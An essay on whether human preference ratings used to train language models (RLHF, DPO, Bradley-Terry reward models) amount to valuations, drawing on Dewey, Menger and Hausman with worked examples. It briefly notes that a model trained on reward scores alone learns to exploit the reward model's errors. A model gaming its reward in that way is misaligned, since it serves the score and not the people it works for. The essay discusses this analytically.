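# Are human preference ratings of AI responses valuations?

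## Preference ratings and what is done with them

Preference ratings are recorded judgments of a language model's responses. A language model, the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces another, called the response. Developers ask people which of two responses is better, or how good a single response is, and use the answers to train and compare models. The people who answer are called raters, whether they are paid to rate responses or do so while using the chatbot for their own purposes.

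A rating task can be very small. The chip maker NVIDIA has released a public dataset of over 40,000 rated pairs of responses, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the guidelines its raters followed. In one example, the prompt is "Who won the Euro 2024", meaning the European football championship. Response 1 is "Spain won the Euro 2024 on July 13th, 2024 in Munich". Response 2 has England winning on 14 July in Berlin. Spain won, on 14 July, in Berlin. Response 1 gets the date and city wrong, while Response 2 gets only the winner wrong, but the winner is what the user asked about, and under the guidelines the rater should rank Response 1 higher. The rater has seven options, which are to mark either response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or to mark neither as valid. Choosing "Response 1 is better than Response 2" is recorded as −2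 in the dataset, and the rater adds a justification of 10 to 50 words. Raters may check facts with a search engine but may not consult a language model. They must skip some prompts, including requests for medical, legal or financial advice.

### Formats and raters

In the simplest format, a rater picks the better of two responses. In graded versions, the rater also says how much better it is. These versions differ in whether they allow a tie. An eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work made raters favor one response, while Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two models, has offered a "tie" button. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these training methods, notes that developers often reduce graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. In other formats, a rater judges a single response, by scoring it from 1 to 5 or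 giving it a thumbs up or down. Stanford's textbook on machine learning from human preferences warns that scores bring calibration problems, since one rater's 4 may be another's 3. The question can also be narrower than overall quality. DeepMind asked raters whether a response broke particular rules, such as a rule against offering financial advice, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026).

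Most raters in published research work for pay. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the literature and found that almost all studies relied on crowdworkers, people who take on small tasks through online platforms. Developers have chosen raters by different standards. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired about 40 contractors after a screening that measured, among other things, how closely candidates agreed with the researchers' rankings. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Anthropic chose its early raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues and did not filter them for agreement. NVIDIA wanted specialists for the harder material, so it required a relevant degree for science prompts,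 software engineering experience for code and fluency for the multilingual part. It ended up with more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions.

Ordinary users also rate responses. ChatGPT has shown its users two responses and asked which they prefer. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presumes that the answers help train a later reward model, though a company may instead use them only to compare its models. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists user data from feedback or bug reports as possible training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026). Some people supply ratings without knowing it. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, one of two used in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), turns Reddit votes on pairs of human-written replies into preferences.

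### From ratings to a trained model

Training on ratings is standardly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). InstructGPT is old, but Ouyang and colleagues described its training in unusual detail, and textbooks still teach the same sequence.

OpenAI began with GPT-3, a model that continued text well but followed instructions badly. Contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate such answers. To collect ratings, OpenAI then had a contractor rank between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 further prompts. Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, all from a few minutes' work. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for responses that raters tend to favour.

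In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer in place of human raters, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI also added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a model trained on the score alone learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Raters who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of the 40 people who had produced it. The main measure of success was again a preference rating, supplemented by automatic tests and narrower questions about truthfulness and toxicity. If most raters'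 judgments had a fault in common, this main comparison would have had it too.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

Fitting a reward model requires a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual rule comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write *r*(A) and *r*(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The probability that a rater chooses A is then

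$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores the first response 1.2 and the second 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and *e* to the power −0.8 is about 0.45. 1/(1 + 0.45) is about 0.69, so the formula predicts that raters will choose the first response 69% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%.

Training reverses this calculation, using known choices to estimate unknown scores. For each pair, the reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.37 if the rater chose the first response and 1.17 if the rater chose the second. Training adjusts the network to lower the average penalty over all pairs, which pushes the scores of chosen responses up and the scores of rejected ones down.

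Only the difference between the scores affects the prediction, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 also give 69%. The formula does not set a zero point, so Ouyang and colleagues had to set one by shifting the scores until the contractors' own answers averaged 0. A comparison also does not show whether the winner is any good. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often just the better of those on offer, and all of them may be wrong. Response 1 on the Euro final, for example, gives a false date and city but still goes into training as a "chosen" answer.

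Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, keeps the formula but skips the separate reward model. *AIR* (2025), a study of preference datasets, names it alongside RLHF as a way of aligning models with preferences. DPO computes a response's score from the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The score is the logarithm of that ratio, multiplied by a constant. Training on the rated pairs directly raises the chosen response's score above the rejected one's, without a reinforcement-learning stage.

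In both methods, the formula has a term for how good a response is but none for what the rater knew. Suppose one rater looks up the Euro final and chooses Response 1, while another, who has never followed football, chooses it because Spain sounds likely. Both choices are recorded as the same data point and move the scores by the same amount. The written justifications might show the difference between the raters, but the formula doesn't use them.

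RLHF rests on a larger assumption, that any preference can be quantified and measured. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace this premise through the history of RLHF in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. Kirk and colleagues add that current practice often treats preferences as stable and universal.

### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, a rating can fall short in reliability or validity. Reliability is how far repeated ratings of the same thing agree, whether by one rater over time or between raters. Validity is how far a rating measures what people take it to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is perfectly reliable, but it is not a valid measure of weight. Averaging ten readings does not remove the error, and neither does averaging over ten scales with the same fault. The faulty scale still shows correctly which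 of two people is heavier, so validity also depends on what the reading is used for.

Developers usually report reliability. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, where choosing at random between two options would produce 50% agreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for the NVIDIA set. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the chance level. The 0.89 describes agreement in the cleaned dataset better than agreement among the raters, because NVIDIA filtered the ratings. Three to five people rated each pair, and NVIDIA kept the three ratings that were closest together and discarded the pair if even those differed by more than two points. Wang and colleagues give this filtering as one reason for the high value.

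High agreement between raters does not show that their ratings are valid, as the same dataset illustrates. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model only on the ratings of code. On the coding part of JudgeBench, which pairs correct code with incorrect code, it picked the right answer 54.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. They suggest this is because the raters were told to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, whereas the test counts only correctness. If so, the ratings may have been a decent measure of what a working programmer wants but a poor measure of whether the program runs. Length raises a similar worry. On RM-Bench, which also pairs correct responses with incorrect ones, the reward model trained on the English ratings preferred a short correct response to a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but to a long incorrect one only 59.8% of the time. For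 the model trained on the multilingual ratings, the rate fell much less, from 84.7% to 78.3%, so a strong preference for length is not inevitable.

### Where human ratings are still in use

Developers rely less on human ratings than they used to wherever a program can check the answer. In mathematics, a program can compare the result with the known solution, and in coding it can run tests, so developers reward the model for being right without asking anyone's opinion. A program can also check whether a model followed some instructions, such as a request for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g. Preferences are still needed to judge the poem's other qualities. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert puts two models' poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side and asks which is better, a question with no correct answer to check against. Wang and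 colleagues also separate what rules can verify from what they cannot, and give engaging stories as an example of what rules cannot verify.

Part of this remainder has gone to LLM judges, language models that rate responses in place of people, partly because human ratings are expensive. In a textbook, Lambert puts a small contract for human ratings at about half a million dollars and says that many newcomers use ratings by models instead. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes an open training set in which a single source with ratings by GPT-4 supplies 340,025 samples, more than the roughly 273,000 from the four sources based on human judgments. *AIR* recommends replacing pairwise comparison with scores from a model. Wang and colleagues object that GPT-4 favours its own responses and those of models trained to resemble it. They paid for human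 raters, but still used GPT-4 Turbo as a judge when they evaluated the finished models. Lambert noted in 2026 that it is not public how much of the training of the latest commercial models relies on human ratings and how much on artificial ones.

People are still involved in the process. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, lists crowd workers' tasks as "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' published terms. Adversarial testing means trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to produce data, even though these companies had the strongest models. Public leaderboards also depend on human votes. Arena, which began as a research benchmark, now sells comparisons of this kind to companies.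 According to Lambert's lecture, its annualised revenue reached about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of launching that service.

Buyers of such comparisons, like developers who train on ratings, assume that the votes measure something. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers must ask whether the answers are preferences at all before asking how to combine them. Even a genuine preference may not be a judgment about what matters and why, so a person who votes may not have valued anything.

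## Liking, preferring and valuing

People can like a thing without having judged whether it is worth having. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) built a theory of value on this difference between "valuing" and "evaluation", or "prizing" and "appraising". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* describes valuing as liking or disliking something, with a tendency to act accordingly. A baby, for example, turns towards a voice or swats away a fly without any idea of what it is after. Habits, such as picking up food with a fork without thinking about the fork, are also valuings. Evaluation begins when someone asks whether they ought to value the thing.

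Dewey's term "valuation" can mislead because he used it both for liking a thing and for judging how much it matters. In the narrower sense that matters for ratings, a valuation is a judgment of how much a thing matters, given a need, what the thing does for that need and what follows from using it. This is close to what Dewey called "evaluation". His "valuing" is close to plain liking, which needs no reasons.

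### From liking to judging

The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a person who cannot digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but eats ice cream out of habit and enjoys it. A child with an ice cream might shout "goody!" and later say "I like ice cream". The shout expresses a liking and the sentence reports one, but neither is a value judgment.

The woman then works out that ice cream is causing her stomach aches. She can no longer simply act on her liking. She could give up ice cream, take pills that prevent the symptoms, or look for a lactose-free kind, so she considers what each would lead to, including whether the pills have side effects and whether the lactose-free ice cream tastes good. She finds that the pills would be a bother and that the substitute tastes just as good, and she concludes that eating the substitute is better than the alternatives. This conclusion is a value judgment,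 and it also changes what she wants. She now looks for lactose-free ice cream and can say why.

According to Dewey, a value judgment is a prediction that if one acted in a certain way, or valued a certain object, certain consequences would follow and one would value them. The woman's judgment therefore contains predictions about her digestion and her own later reaction, and she can test both by buying a tub. If the stomach ache comes back, or if she is sick of the taste after a week, the judgment was wrong and she has reason to revise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the idea as "try it, you'll like it". Dewey treated even the best-confirmed value judgments as provisional, because circumstances change and nobody knows the consequences of untried alternatives.

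People make such judgments to decide how to go on when habit has failed. The woman had a stomach ache to get rid of. A paid rater comparing two answers about lactose intolerance usually has no stomach ache and only has to finish the comparison. The rater can still think about someone else's problem, but the task doesn't require it.

Dewey also denied that people can settle on an end first and only then look for the means. In one of his examples, a walker on her way to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow at one end, and she has poor balance, so getting to the lake becomes less attractive. If she also sees a hungry-looking bear on the far side, she may decide she would rather not be there. What she learns about the means and the consequences changes how much she values the end.

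The same goes for the weight a person gives to different qualities. A man buying a suit usually cares more about price and durability than about style. But if he needs the suit for job interviews and may never wear it again once he has the job, he has reason to give style more weight than usual and durability less. He formed his usual weights for other purchases, so they don't determine how he should weigh the qualities of this suit. Similarly, a rating guideline that fixes in advance how much accuracy counts relative to tone may suit most prompts but be wrong for the one being rated.

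### "Chosen" and "worth choosing"

In *The Construction Of Good*, a chapter of *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), Dewey finds his distinction in ordinary English, where "enjoyed" differs from "enjoyable", "desired" from "desirable" and "satisfying" from "satisfactory". To say that someone has eaten a thing is to report an event, whereas to call it edible is to claim some knowledge of what it does inside the body. To call something satisfactory is to say that it "will do", which is a prediction about how it will serve.

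In preference data, "chosen" means that a rater picked one of two texts, just as "eaten" means that someone ate something. It doesn't mean that the text was worth choosing, but a developer who trains a model to produce more texts like it assumes that it was.

Dewey calls likings "problematic goods" until someone has thought about them, and he compares them to the raw observations with which a science begins. Facts about what people have liked can help in reaching a value judgment, provided that someone considers what led people to like the thing and what came of it. On this view, a developer could use ratings as material for a valuation even if no rater had made one, but the developer would have to do the thinking that the raters had not done.

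A liking and a valuation can also lead to the same choice. A novice and a connoisseur may both like a wine and finish their glasses. The connoisseur can say which features merit the liking, and has tasted enough wines to be fairly sure that nothing else about this one would spoil it, but this difference doesn't show in what they drink.

A valuation can also be quick. Dewey held that what people call tact or intuition is the product of a great deal of earlier thinking. A programmer with twenty years' experience may see within seconds that one of two functions will crash when given an empty list. She has made a valuation, even though she might need several minutes to write down her reasons. So a quick rating is weak evidence that the rater merely liked a response.

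### Useful things, goods and imaginary goods

Economists have asked a similar question about the things people use and buy. Carl Menger, in *Principles of Economics* (1871), the book from which the Austrian school of economics grew, starts from cause and effect. If a person passes from needing something to having the need satisfied, there must be a cause of the change. A thing is a good, according to Menger, only if four conditions hold together:

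1. There is a human need.
2. The thing has properties that enable it to help satisfy the need.
3. People know about this causal connection.
4. They have enough command of the thing to direct it to the need.

Menger calls a thing "useful" if it could serve a need, and a good only if people also know this and can use it for that purpose.

A thing stops being a good if any one of the four conditions fails. In the excerpt Comegna reprints, Menger supposes that the diseases treated with quinine disappear. Quinine would then stop being a good, and so would the stocks of bark it comes from and the specialised skills of the people who cut and peel the trees. If someone who wants bread has flour, salt, yeast and tools but no water or fuel, the fourth condition fails, and the flour is no longer a good for making bread. When the American Civil War cut off Europe's cotton in 1862, the mill workers kept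 their skills, but much of their labour stopped being a good.

In Menger's example, whether quinine is a good can change even though the quinine itself stays the same. He concludes that being a good is a relationship between things and people, not a property of the thing. Much the same is true of a model's responses. The same accurate guide to French divorce law helps someone divorcing in France but not someone whose case falls under Belgian law. A reward model whose only inputs are the prompt and the response can account for this difference only if the prompt indicates which law applies.

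The third condition seems to require only modest knowledge. Doctors in 1871 knew that quinine worked against malaria without knowing how, since nobody identified the parasite that causes the disease until 1880. Menger also writes of human knowledge in general, so the condition could also cover a patient who takes quinine on a doctor's word. A rater who trusts a reliable reference work is in a similar position.

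People sometimes treat a thing as a good when it cannot serve any need. Menger calls these things imaginary goods. People may credit a thing with powers it doesn't have, as with charms, love potions, divining rods and, in Menger's view, most cosmetics. They may also imagine the need, as with medicines for diseases that do not exist. Menger expected imaginary goods to become fewer as people understood the world and themselves better.

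A rater can overlook a useful response or choose one that only seems useful. Suppose a user asks why a program keeps crashing. One response gives a dull one-line fix that works, but the rater doesn't see that it works. In Menger's terms, the fix is useful, but it is not a good to this rater. The other response confidently recommends a command that doesn't exist. If the rater picks it because they believe the command will stop the crashes, they have picked what Menger calls an imaginary good.

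### How much depends on it

In his chapter on value, Menger argues that a good has value only when people need more of it than they have and recognise this. He measures the value of a good by the least important satisfaction that depends on it. Suppose a household has three buckets of water a day, one for drinking, one for cooking and one for the flowers. If it loses any one of them, it will stop watering the flowers, so each bucket is worth only as much to the household as watering the flowers. If the household had only one bucket, its drinking water would depend on that bucket.

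A valuation has to include how much the difference between two responses matters, but a comparison between them doesn't record this. The scale measures how far apart the rater thinks the responses are. A rater may mark one poem about a goldfish as "much better" than another although very little depends on either. The same rater may mark one of two answers about wiring a plug as only "slightly better" because they are nearly identical, although the one difference between them could give somebody an electric shock. A rater could take the stakes into account when choosing a point on the scale, but nobody could tell from the number whether they had.

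For Menger, a thing has value only in relation to someone's needs, and these differ from person to person, as when a short-sighted person needs glasses and someone with perfect sight doesn't. Comegna's summary, which follows Menger's reputation as a subjectivist about value, is right to that extent, but it says that individuals determine all value on the basis of their own subjective interests. Menger writes in his preface that whether a thing is useful to him, whether it has value for him and how great that value is are "fully as independent of my will as any law of chemistry". Glasses with the wrong lenses, for example, are no use to a short-sighted person however much they like them. *Ontology of Economic Objects*, a philosophical paper based on Menger's framework, concludes that his conditions make it possible to settle objectively whether people's views about such objects are correct.

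Dewey and Menger had different purposes, but they agree that a person can be wrong about what is valuable to them, which is the point that matters most for ratings. They also agree that facts about needs, causes and results would show the mistake.

### What a preference is

Developers describe their data as preferences. Hausman (2012) distinguishes four meanings of the word in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*. His dog prefers ground beef to dry dog food, meaning that he enjoys it more. A politician who prefers one policy to another judges it to be better. In the phrase "racial preferences", as applied to hiring or university admissions, the word means giving some people a better chance, without implying enjoyment or a judgment that they are superior. When a waiter asks whether a customer would prefer the soup or the salad, the word refers only to what the customer chooses.

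Ratings can be preferences in any of these senses. A visitor to Arena who votes for the funnier joke compares how much they enjoyed each one. A rater who checks two answers and finds one more accurate makes a comparative evaluation. Another rater may mark down every response that offers financial advice because a rule requires it, and so favour the other responses without thinking them any better. All three have picked something, so all three have expressed a preference in the waiter's sense. If "preference" means no more than this, ratings record preferences by definition, and saying so tells us nothing about what the raters thought.

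Hausman further divides comparative evaluations into partial and total ones. A partial evaluation ranks options by one criterion, and a total evaluation ranks them by everything the person considers relevant. In his example, the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher might object to government health care on ideological grounds but favour strengthening the National Health Service on political ones. To reach a total ranking, she would have to decide how much each consideration counts.

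Hausman argues that preferences in economics mostly are, and should be, total comparative evaluations. He explains why in more detail in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023). Economists explain choices by combining preferences with beliefs and constraints. They assume that a person who knows which options are available takes the one they most prefer. If Jill's moral commitments sometimes affected her choices but weren't part of her preferences, economists could know all her preferences and beliefs and still predict her choices wrongly. So for preferences, beliefs and constraints to determine choices, preferences must include every other influence on those choices.

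Angner criticizes this definition in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), arguing that economics doesn't need an explicit definition of preference at all. He also took Hausman's account to imply that people form preferences by elaborately weighing considerations, which psychology gives little reason to believe. Hausman replies that "total" contrasts with "partial", so a total ranking need not be a careful one. It may rest on a whim, and the person may abandon it after thinking it over.

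Thoma, another critic, would define a preference by what a person does or would choose. Hausman argues against this view with an example from Guala. Tony and Vincent both go to eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it, but Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio, which he wrongly believes is closed. Thoma can answer that the two men face different choices as they see them. Hausman replies that anyone who describes the choices this way is already relying on what goes on in the men's minds.

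Raters can differ in the way Tony and Vincent do. One may choose the longer of two answers because she finds it more useful, while another would rather have the shorter one but chooses the longer, believing that the developer wants detail. The dataset records both choices as votes for the longer answer.

A total preference is not the same thing as a valuation, because it can be uninformed. Someone who picks a response on a whim, with nothing else in mind that seems relevant, has a total preference for it. An electrician who ranks two sets of wiring instructions purely for safety makes a partial evaluation, which may rest on a great deal of knowledge about needs, means and consequences. Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether ratings express preferences at all. Showing that they do would not settle whether they express valuations.

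### Judging only helpfulness

Suppose a developer asks a rater to judge only helpfulness. A user has asked for an email that will trick an elderly man into giving away his bank password. One response is a polished email, and the other is a refusal. A conscientious rater who takes the instructions literally rates the email as more helpful to the user. The same rater would choose the refusal if asked which response the model ought to give. The rating is honest and may even be correct about helpfulness, but it is a partial evaluation. A developer who read it as the rater's preference in Hausman's sense would get that preference backwards.

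Few cases are this stark, but the point holds even when no crime is involved. A helpfulness rating leaves out whatever else the rater cares about, such as fairness to third parties or the effect on a child who might read the answer. A narrow question may still be better, since people may find it easier to answer well, but then somebody has to combine the answers. If a developer collects separate ratings for helpfulness and harm and decides how much each should count, the developer has done the adjudicating that Hausman expects of Thatcher, and no individual rater has made the resulting overall judgment.

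Asking which response is better "overall" brings the task closer to a total evaluation, but the rater still has to guess which considerations belong. Hausman points out that even a choice between one scoop of ice cream and two depends on whether the person has just eaten a large dinner, is on a diet or is wearing a good suit. Economic theory assumes that preferences stay the same across contexts, which would require people to rank complete states of the world, not just numbers of scoops. Hausman calls this an idealisation, since people's everyday preferences are coarser and change with the context. A rater who sees two responses and little about the person who asked has to fill in the rest of the situation or ignore it.

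### The argument in three steps

One can now set out the case against treating ratings as valuations as a short argument:

1. A valuation requires knowledge of a need, of how the thing serves the need and of what follows from using it.
2. Raters usually lack some of this knowledge.
3. So ratings are usually not valuations.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it allows for exceptions. For example, a rater who looks up the winner of Euro 2024 knows what the user wanted and whether each response supplies it, and can see well enough what would follow from believing either one. The second premise is empirical, and how often it holds will vary with the task. The first premise depends on what a valuation is, and is too strong as stated.

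A valuation does not require knowledge. Someone who buys a love potion has a need in view, believes that the potion will serve it, and expects a particular result. These are all the parts of a valuation, so he has made one even though his belief about the potion is false. If valuation required knowledge, nobody could make a mistaken valuation, because a person can only know what is true. But Dewey wanted people to test their value judgments because some of them turn out to be wrong, and Menger's imaginary goods are things that people have judged wrongly.

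The first premise would be more defensible if it required beliefs rather than knowledge. To value a thing, a person must have some belief about the need, how the thing serves it and what will follow. The valuation is sound only if those beliefs are also true and the person has some grounds for them. The revised argument supports the weaker conclusion that ratings are usually not sound valuations. A rater who guesses wrongly what the user needs has still made a valuation, though a mistaken one, while a rater who has not even guessed has made none. Evidence that raters are ignorant does not by itself show whether they have made a mistaken valuation or none at all.

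New information can help tell them apart. The woman who could not digest lactose changed what she wanted when she learned what was causing her stomach aches. Suppose a user with a nut allergy asks for a cake recipe, and a rater chooses one because they believe it contains no nuts. This rater should switch if told that the recipe's marzipan is mostly almonds. A rater who chose the recipe for its neat layout has no such reason to reconsider. The test isn't conclusive, since the second rater might think of the allergy only when someone mentions almonds, and then switch too. Written justifications have a similar limitation, because people can think of a reason after they have chosen.

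The revised premise also needs a limit on how far ahead a person must look, because nobody can foresee everything that will follow from using a response. Dewey's standard was whether a judgment solves the problem in the situation at hand better than the alternatives people have considered or tried. He did not require complete foresight, and he thought that inquiry never reaches complete information. To meet his standard, a rater needs very little knowledge when the question is who won a football match, but much more when it is whether to confront a business partner.

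### Whether liking is enough

A strict subjectivist would reject even the revised premise, holding that a thing is valuable to a person solely because the person likes it. In *The Construction Of Good*, Dewey describes this view as treating enjoyment and value as "two names for one and the same fact". If the subjectivist is right, any rater who sincerely likes a response has valued it, and the argument fails at its first step.

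Dewey replies that subjectivists cannot explain why people should cultivate some tastes and drop others. He says that even those who equate enjoyment with value do not claim that people should go on liking a thing because they once liked it. But if liking is all there is to value, one liking is as good as another, and likings give no guidance when they conflict. He adds that only a child tries to prove that a thing is desirable by repeating "I want it".

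The subjectivist can answer that people may cultivate a taste because they would like to be the sort of person who has it, so a liking still guides them. Dewey concedes that deliberation eventually reaches something a person simply holds dear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he responds that the person can examine this attachment too, at another time and in light of its consequences. That keeps everything open to question, but it does not show that a value could exist without an underlying liking, and Dewey did not believe that one could.

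Dewey also thought it mattered little whether people reserve the word "value" for what they have judged, as long as they distinguish it from what they merely like. A subjectivist can draw this distinction without giving up subjectivism, since "I like this" and "this will still serve me next week" are different statements. Others take a middle position, on which a person's good depends on what they would want if they were well informed. This is closer to Dewey's view, though he would not have treated it as a fixed standard.

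Subjectivism supports the usual practice of rating less than it may seem to. If a response has value for people because they like it, then a contractor who likes an answer written for a stranger has shown only that the answer is valuable to the contractor. The developer still has to predict whether the stranger will like it, and that prediction is a claim about cause and effect that may be false. The theory works best when people rate answers to their own questions. Even then, a rating covers only the moment when they gave it, and they may dislike the answer after following it.

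### Jokes and poems

Humour and poetry raise a harder objection. Someone who laughs at a joke doesn't seem to need to know anything more to find it funny. Asking what need the joke serves and what follows from it seems likely to make them miss the humour.

Dewey partly allows for this. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), he writes that to value a thing means first to prize it and only secondarily to judge it. He also says that intrinsic values are not objects of judgment and, as intrinsic, cannot be compared. A reader's delight in a poem would therefore seem to fall outside the argument. But a rater who picks one poem over another has compared them, which is more than cherishing one. The rater may be reporting which poem they enjoyed more, as in Hausman's example of the dog, or may have judged that one is the better poem.

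If the question is which joke amused the rater more, comparing their enjoyment of the jokes answers it. This is better seen as a case where the conditions are easy to meet than as an exception to them. The rater wanted to be amused, the joke amused them, and their laughter was the result that mattered. They learned all of this by reading the joke.

A rater's own enjoyment is weaker evidence of a joke's value when the joke is for somebody else. For example, a user may want a joke for a retirement speech that the retiring man's wife and former boss will hear. How hard the rater laughed is some evidence of whether the room will laugh, but poor evidence of whether the speaker will regret telling it. Similarly, a poem about an optimistic goldfish might be for a four-year-old or for a literary magazine, and a rater who doesn't know which can report only their own pleasure.

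Knowledge can also change the pleasure itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on Dewey's theory, a listener who knows some music theory hears a piece change key, forms expectations and enjoys how the composer fulfils or upsets them. A critic's task is to point out features that help other people experience the work more fully. Dewey extended this to tools. Someone mending a shelf may enjoy how well the hammer's weight suits the task, and that pleasure includes an understanding of what hammers are for. Similarly, a rater who misses the allusion in a joke may truthfully report not laughing, but a rater who caught it would have had more to judge.

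The novice's enjoyment still matters, because most readers of a birthday poem are not critics either, and a developer who wants to please them may learn more from ordinary readers than from poets. Critics can also miss things. Dewey warned that judging a new work by established standards may prevent people from seeing what is new in it.

### Three ways to fall short

Suppose a tenant asks a language model to write a letter to get her landlord to fix a leaking roof. The model writes a friendly letter and a stern one that cites a housing law. Three raters all choose the stern letter.

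Anna reads both letters quickly and likes the sound of the stern one. She has not thought about the tenant, the landlord or the roof. Her rating accurately records what she liked, but it expresses no valuation, because she has not judged that the stern letter is the right one to send, though it may be.

Ben thinks about what the tenant needs. He believes landlords give way when a tenant cites the law, so he expects this letter to get the roof mended. But the law the letter cites covers only public housing, and the tenant rents privately. The landlord's solicitor will see this at once. Ben has made a mistaken valuation, and the letter is an imaginary good.

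Chloe has been told to judge only how clear and well organised the letters are. She edits official letters for a living, and she is right that the stern one is clearer and that clarity helps a reader understand what the writer wants. Her valuation is sound, but if the developer uses it to train a model to write letters that get roofs mended, it is a valuation of something other than what the developer wanted to measure. The problem is the mismatch between what she judged and how her rating is used, so it would not arise if the same rating were used in a study of clear writing. It can also arise without instructions, for example when raters choose the answer that would suit them and the developer wants to know what would suit the user.

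All three ratings enter the dataset as the same choice, but they need different corrections. Anna might make a valuation if the task gave her a reason to think about the tenant. Ben has already made one, but he needs to learn what the law covers or what became of the letter. Chloe answered the question she was asked, so more information about housing law would not improve her rating. The developer would have to ask her a different question or use her answer only as a measure of clarity. A rating can also have more than one fault, since a rater who looks only at clarity may misjudge the clarity too.

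## Knowledge of the need

A valuation starts from a need, so a rater who values a response must have some belief about what the person who asked wanted. How hard that is to work out depends on who asked the question. In first-person rating, people rate answers to their own questions, as when a ChatGPT user picks between two replies to a question they just typed. In third-person rating, people rate answers to a stranger's question.

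Most paid rating is third-person, meaning that raters judge responses to someone else's request. OpenAI told the InstructGPT contractors that they would see a "text-based description of a task, submitted by a user". Ouyang and colleagues defined a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention and helps the user solve their task, but the contractors had to infer that intention from the text. Visitors to Arena usually rate in the first person, since they write the prompts themselves, although someone who types a riddle only to see which model solves it has no need beyond testing the models.

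### "How do I bring down a fever?"

Suppose this question is the whole prompt, and a rater compares two responses. Response A gives the usual adult doses of paracetamol and ibuprofen, how many hours to leave between doses, and who should avoid each drug. Response B says that a baby under three months with a temperature of 38 °C or more needs to see a doctor urgently. It lists warning signs, such as a baby who is limp or hard to wake, and ends with a sentence about fluids and paracetamol for everyone else.

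A nurse on an adult ward would be better off with Response A. She already knows about babies, and Response B leaves out the doses she wants to check.

The parent of a newborn would be much better off with Response B. At that age a fever may be the only early sign of a serious infection, so spending an hour trying to cool the baby at home would delay treatment the baby may need. The adult doses in Response A would be dangerous for a newborn.

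A novelist writing about a baby who falls ill in 1916 can't use the treatments in either response, because chemists did not sell these drugs until decades later. She might still prefer Response B, because she can use its warning signs as the baby's symptoms. She would then choose the same response as the parent, but for a reason unrelated to safety.

Given the same prompt and responses, a rater who pictures the nurse and a rater who pictures the parent will choose differently, and each may be right about the person they have in mind. A rater who pictures nobody may choose the response that reads better.

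Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, describe this problem with a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen. Sen calls a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" otherwise. Pitis and colleagues think that many comparisons of responses, perhaps most, require non-basic judgments. The better answer to a medical question, for example, may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor. Judgments about answers to the Euro 2024 question are much closer to basic, because nearly everyone who asks who won wants the winning team's name.

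### Guessing who asked

In the model that Pitis and colleagues propose, a user has an intent and writes a prompt that only partly specifies it. The rater infers an intent from the prompt and then judges the responses by it. When several intents are possible, an ideal rater would weigh them by their probability:

$$u(x, y) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\; u((x, z), y)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is a response and *z* is a possible context, such as "the patient is a newborn". The value of a response to the prompt alone is its average value over the possible contexts, weighted by how likely each context is.

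Suppose a rater thinks that 95% of the people who ask about fevers are treating an adult and 5% are treating a newborn, and that Response A is 1 point better than Response B for an adult but 40 points worse for a newborn. The expected advantage of Response A is then 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 40 = −1.05, so the rater should choose Response B. A rater who considered only the most likely case, an adult, would choose Response A. The numbers in this example are invented, and a real rater would also have to guess them.

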